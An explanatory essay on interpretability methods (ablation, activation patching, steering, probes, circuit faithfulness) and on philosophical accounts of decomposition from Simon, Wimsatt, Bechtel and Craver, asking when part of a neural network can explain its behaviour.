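# When it is legitimate to explain a neural network by studying only part of it

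## What it means to explain a network by one of its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Developers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training sets its internal numbers, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what each one is for. Researchers therefore usually study a few parts at a time. They might report that a handful of components lets a language model recall which city a landmark is in, or that one direction in its internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. Such an account is a subsystem explanation, which explains something the whole model does by citing only some of its parts.

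Much of the interest in explaining a network by one of its parts comes from AI safety. If deception (causing or trying to cause a false belief in another because the belief serves some end) depended on an identifiable part of a model, developers could monitor or remove that part. How reasonable it is to hope for this depends on when an explanation can leave out most of a network and still be good. Researchers and philosophers disagree about that, partly because they mean different things by "part" and "explain".

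### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

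A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head reads information from the stream at earlier tokens and adds it to the stream at the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function to that sum, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

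Heads and neurons communicate only by reading from and writing to the residual stream. This makes a part easier to study alone in some ways and harder in others. The contributions add up, so an experimenter can subtract one head's output and leave the other terms in the sum unchanged. A head also works in a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, and two heads can write to slices that don't overlap. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this separation, and many components share the stream. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one.

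### What can count as a part

The obvious candidates are the units in the architecture diagram, which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares with less obvious ones. Whole layers are few enough to test one by one, but each carries so much information that a researcher who learns that layer 14 matters still knows little about how. Neurons are much finer units, but a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one might respond to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Sets of neurons can capture more, but *n* neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets. Attention heads are easy to list and often do something recognizable, though most perform several functions.

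A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers often take a feature, meaning a property the model represents, to correspond to a direction, partly because a model can store more features than it has neurons (superposition). A subspace extends this idea to several dimensions. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers can't check them all and have to train or construct a tool to find useful ones. The part they end up studying therefore depends to some extent on their choices as well as on the model.

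A part can also span many units. A circuit, for example, is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism for one behaviour. A part may also be a set of weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed after training, unlike activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that a functional part need not be a unit that the designers specified. Their example is a curve-detecting circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, which a team at OpenAI traced through five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. The team later set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original did, which is about the strongest kind of evidence for a part.

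Identifying a part of a network is separate from saying what it does. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) adopts a distinction between decomposition and localization from the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson. Decomposition divides a system into parts, or its task into sub-tasks, while localization assigns a function or behaviour to a particular part. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A plausible decomposition of this task has the model identify the landmark, work out that the sentence calls for a location, and retrieve the right one. This decomposition could be correct even if all three sub-tasks were spread throughout the model. The further claim that certain MLP blocks, for example, do the retrieving is a localization,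 and it needs its own evidence.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between starting with a network's parts and looking for their roles, and starting with a role and looking for a part that plays it. Searches for deception mostly take the second approach. They may return a part even when no part of the model plays that role.

### Ablation, patching, steering and probes

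To ablate a part, researchers remove its contribution and record what changes. The crudest method sets the part's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the part's usual output and zero is an arbitrary substitute. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes information that varies across the prompts, such as which name an attention head passes on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the head passes on a name.

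Activation patching copies a part's activity from one run of the model into another. To find out which part handles the landmark, an experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activity of one MLP block. The experimenter then runs "The Colosseum is in", replaces the block's activity with the saved activity, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Ablating the same block might spoil the answer for many other reasons, such as the block helping with English in general. Patching changes the landmark and controls for the rest. Patching can be done in two directions, which people easily confuse. Putting activity from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary for the behaviour. Putting clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result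 implies the other, and that both hold only for the kinds of prompt the experimenter used.

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs, or subtracts one. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as

h′ = h + α n̄ v

where h is the activation at some layer, v is a direction of length one, α sets the strength and n̄ adjusts for the fact that activations are larger in some layers than in others. The usual recipe for v is to average the activations on prompts that express a behaviour, average them again on prompts that suppress it, and take the difference. If steering works, then pushing along v is enough to change the behaviour. It doesn't follow that v serves that behaviour alone. Ong and colleagues steered three open-weight models and scored 67 behaviours each time: between 33% and 50% of the pairs they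 tested showed a significant side effect, while random directions did almost nothing. In one of the models, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, yet steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds that steering can damage unrelated capabilities, and that the usable range depends on the behaviour, the direction, the layer and the model.

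A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Because probing changes nothing in the model, it is easy to do, but it is also the weakest of these tools as evidence about causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the ways an accurate probe can mislead. It may pick up a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. The activations may contain the information without later layers ever using it. A powerful enough probe can also reach high accuracy by fitting noise.

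*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) directly tests whether the features a probe uses also affect the model's behaviour. The experimenters broke a model's activations into features and ranked them twice, once by how heavily a probe weighted them and once by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Disturbing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. A smaller group of features affected both, so a probe can identify a cause of the model's behaviour, but its accuracy doesn't show that it has.

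### Effects and interactions

Ablation and patching yield numbers, and the usual number is a difference. Let *m* be some measure of the model's output, for instance the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". The effect of a component A is how much *m* drops when an experimenter replaces A's activity with something else:

E(A) = m(normal run) − m(run with A replaced)

Mueller and colleagues call this the indirect effect, because it concerns the influence of the input that passes through A on its way to the output. With two components the experimenter can replace each alone and then both together. The interaction is what the joint effect contains beyond the two single ones:

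I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

Suppose A and B form an OR gate, so the output is 1 when at least one of them is working and 0 otherwise. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is +1. If they instead form an AND gate, the output is 1 only when both are working. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, so the interaction is −1. A researcher who tested components one at a time would conclude that neither matters in the OR case, and would count the same loss twice in the AND case.

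When part of a trained model is removed, other parts can compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads in GPT-2 small whose removal lowers the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because other heads compensate. Removing the three along with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Even the effect of a single component depends on the state of the rest of the network during the measurement. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that corrupting a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run measure different quantities, and that the difference is exactly an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. This interaction is small when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly alike, and it vanishes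 if the part of the network downstream responds linearly over the range in question.

The two measurements don't always agree. For subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one word, they rank the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For a task in which the model has to complete a span of years with a later year, the correlation is 0.513, and in the larger GPT-2 XL it falls to 0.10. On that task, a head's importance depends on which measurement is used. The outputs of the heads add up in the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues say, but the effects of those outputs need not be additive.

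### What the explanation implies about everything else

We can make a network small enough to understand by studying only part of it, or by describing the whole network coarsely. Erik Jenner's essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* contrasts these approaches, naming them after two ways to shrink a set in mathematics. A subset keeps only some of the elements, and a quotient groups elements together and treats each group as one. A chapter of a book is like a subset because it contains every word of one part and nothing of the rest, while a summary is like a quotient because it covers the whole book roughly, without the original sentences.

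Jenner suggests, as an intuition more than a theorem, that a full account of a few components tends to predict the model's behaviour precisely on a narrow range of inputs, while a coarse account of the whole model predicts some properties of the output on many inputs but never the exact output. A full account of a part can also cover nearly the whole network, as when researchers reverse-engineered a small network that does modular addition and ended up explaining nearly everything it did.

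Subsystem explanations belong on the subset side, but they also include a claim about the rest of the network, usually a very coarse one. Someone who explains the output "Rome" by citing a few MLP blocks is committed to one of three claims about all the other components.

The strongest claim about one part of a network is that the other parts are irrelevant to the behaviour being explained, so deleting them would leave it intact. This is rarely true of a language model, if only because the model needs other parts to process the English text.

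A more modest assumption is that the other parts matter but contribute the same thing in every case under study. Mean ablation and patching both rely on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's. The experiment can find the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. The researcher has therefore explained why the model answered "Germany" *rather than* "America", which is only part of why it answered "Germany".

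Or the rest of the network may vary from case to case but affect the part only through a few quantities, which the explanation can treat as inputs. Some artificial transformers meet this condition almost by construction. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, storing each variable in its own slice of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these programs and found that interactions were practically zero throughout 99 of them. They warn that trained models probably differ, so compiled models are an easy test of a method.

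### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into measurements. They studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one of their names. If Mary and John visit a shop and the sentence ends "John gave a drink to", the right name is "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. If M is the full model and C is the circuit, then F(C) is the average performance on the task after everything outside C is mean-ablated.

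A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model, so that the gap |F(M) − F(C)| between their scores is small. The circuit reached 87% of the model's performance when the rest of the model was knocked out, meaning that the output of each part outside the circuit was set to its average over a particular set of sentences. A different set could give a different score.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the story. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, side by side, and succeeds if either does. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, and yet the model uses both. Completeness is the requirement that catches this. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the model should have similar results:

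|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small.

Suppose the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still has C₂, so the gap between them is large and reveals that the circuit omitted C₂. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check in practice, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and natural groups of heads produced only small gaps, but a search for subsets with large gaps found some of up to 3.09, compared with a full-model score of 3.56.

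Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components such that, once K is removed, also removing v makes a real difference to the behaviour. In the two-circuit example, every component of C₁ passes this test, because once C₂ is removed, breaking C₁ destroys the behaviour. The definition allows K to be removed first because a redundant component would otherwise always look unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda note that many published circuits are not claimed to be minimal.

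A circuit could score well on all three and still leave open whether it explains the behaviour. There are four main positions on this question. Those who follow the economist Herbert Simon hold that a part can explain on its own when its ties to the rest of the system are weak compared with the ties inside it. Those who draw on the philosopher Carl Craver hold that a part belongs in the explanation if experiments show that intervening on it changes the behaviour in the right way, and that the behaviour's occurrence changes the part. Pragmatists reply that whether an explanation is adequate depends on its purpose, so an account good enough for monitoring a model may be useless for repairing it. Others argue that some systems can't be explained part by part, because the behaviour arises from how the whole system is organized.

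## The view that weak coupling makes a part explainable on its own

Astronomers often treat a star as a unit, and biologists do the same with cells, although both are complicated inside. Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that this usually works because the parts of many systems form groups, with strong interactions inside each group and only weak ones between groups. He called such systems nearly decomposable. Someone who studies one group can leave out most of what the others are doing, and the strength of the interactions between groups gives some idea of how wrong the result will be.

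### Strong blocks and weak links

We can state this precisely with a square table that lists a system's elementary parts along both sides and shows in each cell how strongly one part acts on another. If the members of each group are listed next to each other, the large entries in a nearly decomposable system all fall in square blocks along the diagonal. The entries outside the blocks are zero or small, and Simon writes ε (epsilon) for their upper bound. If ε were zero, the groups would be separate systems with no effect on one another.

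The investigator has some choice in where to set ε. Simon's chemical example uses the strengths of bonds between atomic nuclei. Covalent bonds have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10, so an ε just below the covalent figure divides the system into molecules. A much lower ε would count molecules joined by hydrogen bonds as one block. In *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, Yang (2025) points out that the tables for real systems usually don't fall into neat blocks. Yang sorts the interactions by order of magnitude and looks for groups at each level separately.

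If a table like this governs how a system changes over time, each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregate quantities such as their averages. Ando and Simon (1961) had already given the mathematics in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. They represent the system as a set of independent subsystems plus one small system in which a single variable stands for each group. An explanation of one group can therefore ignore the other groups over short periods and replace each of them with one number over long periods.

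### Heat in a building with two rooms

Simon illustrates this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. A version small enough to work out by hand has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The heat exchange rate is 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 per hour between cubicles that face each other across the wall.

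| | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A₁** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A₂** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B₁** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B₂** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Each cubicle's temperature moves towards those of its neighbours. For the first one,

dA₁/dt = 1 × (A₂ − A₁) + 0.01 × (B₁ − A₁)

and the other three equations have the same form. The gap between two cubicles in a room shrinks at a rate of about 2 per hour, because one cools while the other warms. For the same reason, the gap between the two rooms' averages shrinks at a rate of 0.02. A gap that shrinks at rate *r* has a fraction e^(−*rt*) left after *t* hours. After three hours, then, about 0.25% of the differences within rooms remain (e⁻⁶), but 94% of the difference between rooms (e^(−0.06)).

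Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 28 and 20 degrees and those in room B at 14 and 10. Three hours later both cubicles in A are at about 23.65 degrees, to within a few hundredths, and both in B are at about 12.35. An investigator who had never heard of room B would have predicted 24 for room A, which is wrong by only a third of a degree. That prediction gets worse with time, and after ten days both rooms are within a tenth of a degree of 18. But to get the slow change right, the investigator needs only room B's average. If its cubicles had started at 22 and 2 instead of 14 and 10, room A's average would have followed exactly the same course. (In a less symmetrical building, this would be only approximately true.)

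If the rate across the wall rises to 0.5, the difference between the rooms shrinks at a rate of 1. That is half as fast as the differences within them, whereas before it was a hundred times slower. After three hours, 5% of the difference between the rooms is left. Room A is at about 18.3 degrees, so the prediction of 24 is off by 5.7. There is no longer a period in which the rooms have settled internally but barely affected each other, so neither of Simon's results is useful.

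The rate of 0.01 was weak only by comparison with 1. If the partitions insulated as well as the wall, heat flow would not divide the building into rooms, however small the rates were. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, derived how the accuracy of the approximation depends on both the strongest coupling between groups and how well each group resists being split further. A claim that part of a network is weakly connected to the rest therefore also needs a measure of how strongly that part is connected internally.

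### Why nearly decomposable systems might be common

Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all thinkable systems, and the smaller ε has to be, the fewer there are. He still thinks they are common in nature, and he argues for this with a parable about two watchmakers.

Tempus and Hora both make watches with about 1,000 parts. Tempus has to assemble each watch in one go, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption undoes only a few parts' work. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus then completes about 44 watches in every million attempts, while Hora completes about nine subassemblies out of ten. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times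 as long per watch. (Counting the expected steps exactly gives about 2,000, but Simon doesn't ask anyone to take his figure seriously.) If complex things form by chance out of simpler ones, those with stable intermediate parts will appear much sooner than those without.

Povich and Craver argue in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that we should expect to find nearly independent parts wherever something stays stable despite random disturbances. Damage to one such part leaves the others working, and repairing it doesn't disturb them. Evolution doesn't assemble animals one component at a time, but they reply that this doesn't affect their argument, which is about stability.

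A better objection is that the watchmaker argument explains how a system might have started out nearly decomposable, but not why it would stay that way. Bechtel and Richardson point out in *Discovering Complexity* (1993) that parts which began as independent units can specialize and come to rely on each other. Mitochondria were once free-living organisms, and now nobody can understand how they work without considering the cell around them.

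The argument is weaker still for a neural network. Training usually adjusts all the weights together, so no part has to remain stable on its own until the others are finished. The closest equivalent to the interrupting phone call is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) found that dropout greatly increased its measure of modularity. But not every network is trained with dropout, and dropout disturbs single neurons, so it isn't obvious that it favours the large, recognizable parts that researchers would like to find.

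Simon also raises the possibility that the world looks nearly decomposable only because we fail to notice or understand the systems that aren't. He thinks this is at most half the truth. Still, interpretability researchers choose which behaviours to study and which results to publish, and behaviours that are easy to decompose are more likely to be chosen at both stages. A list of successful circuits is therefore poor evidence about how decomposable models are in general.

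### Degrees of decomposability

Near-decomposability is a point on a scale. In 1970 the biologist Richard Levins divided systems into three kinds, a classification that Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, later developed. In an aggregate system, the property of interest is just a statistic of the parts, such as a total or a mean. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, the arrangement matters, but an engineer can still learn everything about each component by testing it separately. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may not even be clear what the parts are.

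Wimsatt gives four conditions that a property must meet to be a mere aggregate:

1. It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for similar ones.
2. It stays the same in kind, changing at most in amount, when someone adds or removes parts.
3. It stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts it back together in different groupings.
4. The parts don't help or hinder each other in producing it.

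Mass meets all four conditions, but volume doesn't, since salt and water take up less room mixed than apart. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, fails the fourth condition because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately. This condition is closely related to the interaction I(A, B) between two components of a network, which is zero when their effects are additive.

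A property can easily be mistaken for an aggregate. Wimsatt considers a chain of amplifiers, each of which multiplies a signal by a fixed amount. The total amplification is the product of these amounts, so the order of the amplifiers makes no difference. But real amplifiers multiply by a constant amount only within a certain range of signals, so their order does matter. Even ideal amplifiers can't be swapped freely if some are wired in parallel. Their independence depended on the test conditions as much as on the amplifiers themselves. Similarly, two attention heads might have independent effects on short, similar prompts but interact strongly on others.

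Whether the parts of a system are weakly coupled also depends on how one divides it. Biologists can often predict how common a combination of chromosomes will be among sperm or eggs by multiplying the frequencies of the individual chromosomes. The same calculation fails for genes in the same organism, because genes on one chromosome tend to be inherited together. Similarly, a network might be strongly coupled when divided into neurons but much less so when divided into directions.

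Bechtel and Richardson place systems on a scale from aggregative, through component, to integrated. Their component systems are Simon's nearly decomposable systems. The organization of such a system determines what the whole does, but each part's behaviour depends mostly on the part itself. In an integrated system, the organization also largely determines what each part does, through feedback and mutual correction.

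| Levins | Bechtel and Richardson | What an isolated part reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Aggregative | Its contribution to the total | Mass |
| Composed | Component, or nearly decomposable | What it does, but not what the whole does | An electronic circuit |
| Evolved | Integrated, or minimally decomposable | Little about its role in the whole | Mitochondria in a cell |

The information needed to explain a system grows quickly as you move down this table. Bechtel and Richardson borrow an example from genetics. Describing the genetic make-up of a population with six genes, each with two versions, takes six numbers if the genes are independent and up to 63 if they are linked. With ten genes, it takes 10 numbers if they are independent and up to 1,023 if they are linked.

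But strong coupling may be less of a problem than this suggests. In *Decomposing complexity*, a study of how biochemists explain chemical pathways in cells, White (2016) argues that the right test is whether a part obeys the same causal laws inside the system as in isolation, not whether the system is nearly decomposable. White thinks Bechtel and Richardson make too much of feedback and nonlinearity. Two parts could affect each other constantly and still be explainable separately if each passed White's test. White doubts that biochemical pathways generally pass this test either.

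An attention head passes White's test trivially, because it computes the same function of the residual stream whatever the rest of the model is doing. Only its input changes. A head might copy names in one context and do something quite different in another while following the same rule, and that rule may be far too complicated to count as an explanation. So the test seems too easy for a network if we apply it to the exact computation. It becomes interesting when we apply it to a short description, such as "this head copies names", and ask whether the description stays true as the rest of the model varies.

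### What coupling could mean in a network

Ando and Simon's mathematics is about systems that change over time at fixed rates. When a transformer processes a prompt, it runs through its layers once and stops, so there is no short run or long run. Depth is a bit like time, since each layer adds to the residual stream much as each hour changes a cubicle's temperature. But every layer has different weights and responds nonlinearly, so no single matrix describes the whole process.

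Using one thermometer per room also relied on heat evening out, since the cubicles in a room soon reached the same temperature, whatever they had started at. Nothing forces the neurons in a group to converge like this, and they generally don't, so their average may leave out the detail that the next layer uses. A weak connection can also determine whether a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires whenever *a* − *b* + 0.01*c* is positive, and *a* and *b* are equal on every input. Whether it fires then depends only on *c*, even though the weight on *c* is a hundred times smaller than the other two.

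Simon's two results correspond to two assumptions we can make about the rest of a network when we explain only part of it. One is that we can hold the rest at typical values and still predict what the part does. The other is that the rest affects the part only through a few quantities. Whether either assumption holds depends on the network's coupling, which researchers have measured in at least three ways.

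The easiest way to measure coupling is to look at the weights. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph, with the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the links, and uses graph clustering to look for groups. This graph leaves out the biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. A large negative bias can keep a neuron silent on every input, so that its weights have no effect, however large they are. The sizes of the weights are also partly arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's bias and incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the graph but not what the network computes.

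Parts of a network with separate weights may still not perform separate tasks. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks to form clusters that interact as little as possible. This training made the circuits smaller, but it didn't make the clusters specialize more by task.

Another approach is to record which neurons are active together. This at least measures what the network does when it runs, but two parts can be correlated just because they respond to the same thing. If one group of neurons responds to French text and another to accented letters, their activity will rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Correlation can also miss a real dependence. A neuron whose output is the same on every input is correlated with nothing, although later neurons may depend on that output.

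The third measure, causal interaction, comes closest to what Simon needed. Lange and colleagues take the idea from the roboticist Hod Lipson. First measure how much the system's performance depends on some chunk of it, and then measure how much that dependence itself depends on things outside the chunk. The more it does, the less the chunk's function is localized. Lange and colleagues express this as a second derivative,

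∂²L / ∂hᵢ ∂hⱼ

where L is the network's error on its task and hᵢ and hⱼ are the activities of two neurons. If the error were hᵢ + hⱼ, this would be zero, because the effect of changing one neuron wouldn't depend on the other. If it were hᵢ × hⱼ, the effect of changing either would depend entirely on the other. The derivative covers only tiny changes, while I(A, B) does the same job for removing or replacing whole components.

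Simon's table makes sense for a network again if its entries are interactions. A group of components is nearly decomposable from the rest if its interactions with outsiders are small compared with those inside it. For the heads of GPT-2 small, this means measuring 10,296 pairs, which is feasible. But pairwise measurements may miss some groups. Suppose three heads do the same job and any one of them is sufficient. Removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction among them is zero. The heads look unrelated in the table, and their shared role becomes visible only when all three are removed.

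The choice of measure affects which neurons are grouped together. Lange and colleagues grouped the neurons of small image classifiers in several ways, some based on how neurons respond to inputs and others on how they affect outputs. Methods of the same type usually produced similar groups, but groups from the two types had little in common. A cluster of neurons that respond alike may be worth studying, but that similarity doesn't show that the cluster works independently of the other neurons.

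### The residual stream as a shared hub

The residual stream looks like a serious problem for this approach, because every component in a transformer reads from it and writes to it. Simon found a similar problem in economics. Most industries depend strongly on only a few others, so a table of the flows between them is close to nearly decomposable, except that consumption has strong links to almost everything. He treated consumption as a special case and said that the notion of decomposability needed a slight modification, rather than concluding that economies can't be decomposed.

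The obvious modification is to set the hub aside and check whether the rest of the table separates into blocks. This is harder in a transformer than in an economy because the residual stream is only a running total, with no behaviour of its own. Fixing its contents cuts every route by which one layer influences the next, so the components would look independent even if they normally interact.

*Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that some layers communicate through low-rank subspaces, meaning that one layer writes to a few dimensions of the residual stream and a later layer reads from them. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions, while the stream has 768 even in the smallest version of the model. So the stream could connect every component to every other, but it needn't do so in practice, and it is more useful to ask how much of it any two components share.

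Such a channel is narrow but can still be strong. Three numbers can completely determine what a later head does, which makes the two heads strongly coupled by any causal measure. Simon's short-run result fails for them, since nobody can predict the later head while ignoring the earlier one. Something like the long-run result still holds, because the later head depends on the earlier layers only through those three numbers. An explanation of the later head can therefore take them as inputs without covering how the earlier layers computed them.

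Other influences reach every component at once. Most transformers rescale the residual stream according to its overall size before each block reads it, so a component that writes a very large vector in one direction shrinks what later blocks read in all other directions. An explanation can often treat this scale as constant. But an ablation that removes a large vector from the stream also changes the scale, which can alter the behaviour of heads that never used the information in that vector.

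## The view that intervening on a part shows whether it belongs to the mechanism

A part can belong to a mechanism no matter how strongly it interacts with everything around it. A car's engine turns the axle and the axle turns the wheels, and an explanation of how the car moves has to mention all three. The ashtray is also part of the car, but it doesn't belong in the explanation, and neither does the air conditioning, although the engine drives it. *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2017) uses this example to illustrate constitutive relevance, the relation that the engine has to the car's movement and the ashtray lacks.

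The best-known account of how to detect this relation comes from Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Neuroscientists often damage or stimulate a brain region to see how behaviour changes, or give someone a task and record what the region does. Craver argued that a combination of such experiments can show that a part belongs to a mechanism. By his standard, a good explanation of this type describes all the relevant components and nothing else, so a test of whether a part is relevant can also be used to judge an explanation.

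### Mutual manipulability

Craver's test, mutual manipulability, applies to a system S and something inside it, X. What X does is relevant to what S does if three conditions hold:

1. **Parthood:** X is a part of S.
2. **Bottom-up:** an experimenter can change what S does by changing what X does.
3. **Top-down:** an experimenter can change what X does by changing what S does.

Both changes must be possible in the circumstances the explanation is about. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. Silencing a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML interferes with the retreat, and setting off the retreat with a touch makes ALML fire. ALML is therefore relevant to the retreat. It needn't be relevant to anything else the worm does, because every mechanism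 is for a particular activity.

Testing only whether changing the part changes the whole, or only the reverse, would let in parts that don't belong. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, shows this with the brakes of a bicycle. A loose mudguard can jam the brakes, so changing the mudguard can change the braking, but squeezing the brake lever does nothing to the mudguard. The speedometer's reading drops whenever the brakes work, but switching the speedometer off doesn't affect the brakes. The brake cable passes both tests, since squeezing the lever moves it and holding it still disables the brakes.

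Craver applied the same test to brain imaging. Many brain scans measure blood flow, which rises and falls as people perform a task. He argued that blood flow is not part of the mechanism, because preventing the rise wouldn't stop anyone from performing the task.

Craver's account was unclear from the start about how much a failed experiment proves. He gave a rule for irrelevance: X is irrelevant if an experimenter can change neither S through X nor X through S. This rule doesn't cover blood flow, which changes with the task, but Craver still excluded blood flow because it failed in one direction. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, take this as evidence that he originally treated both directions as necessary. Craver and colleagues later say that when a part passes the test in only one direction, its relevance is undetermined.

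### Why nobody can change a whole without changing its parts

Craver took his notion of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. In that theory, testing whether X affects Y requires an ideal, or surgical, intervention on X. The intervention must override X's usual causes, must not be correlated with Y's other causes, and must not affect Y except through X. Drug trials use placebos for a similar reason, because taking a pill might help patients by reassuring them, whatever it contains.

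Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that no intervention on a whole can be surgical with respect to its components. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when something touches it. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The argument runs as follows:

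1. The leaf movement can't change unless something in the cells changes too. (Philosophers say that the movement *supervenes* on what the cells do.)
2. So anything that causes a change in the movement, such as a touch, also causes a change in at least one of the processes in the cells.
3. The touch could do this in three ways. It could change the movement, which then changes the cells. It could change the cells, which then change the movement. Or it could affect the movement and the cells by separate routes.
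4. A whole and its own parts can't cause each other, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. Saying a whole sentence doesn't cause you to say the first half of it.
5. The touch must therefore affect the movement and the cells by separate routes. But then it reaches the cells by a route that bypasses the movement, and a surgical intervention isn't allowed to do that.

This argument applies to more than mimosas, so no component of any mechanism can meet the top-down condition. It follows that no mechanism has components if the condition is necessary for relevance, and that Craver's test is harmless but never applies if the condition is only sufficient.

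Woodward later loosened the definition of an intervention, so that an intervention on a whole may also change the parts on which the whole depends. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that the experiments then lose their value as evidence. Suppose a power cut stops a lift and puts out the light inside it. The power cut is enough to explain both changes, and nobody would conclude that the light helps to move the lift. In the same way, if a touch affects the leaf movement and the cells by separate routes, the touch alone explains why they change together. The predicted results are the same whether or not the cells constitute the movement.

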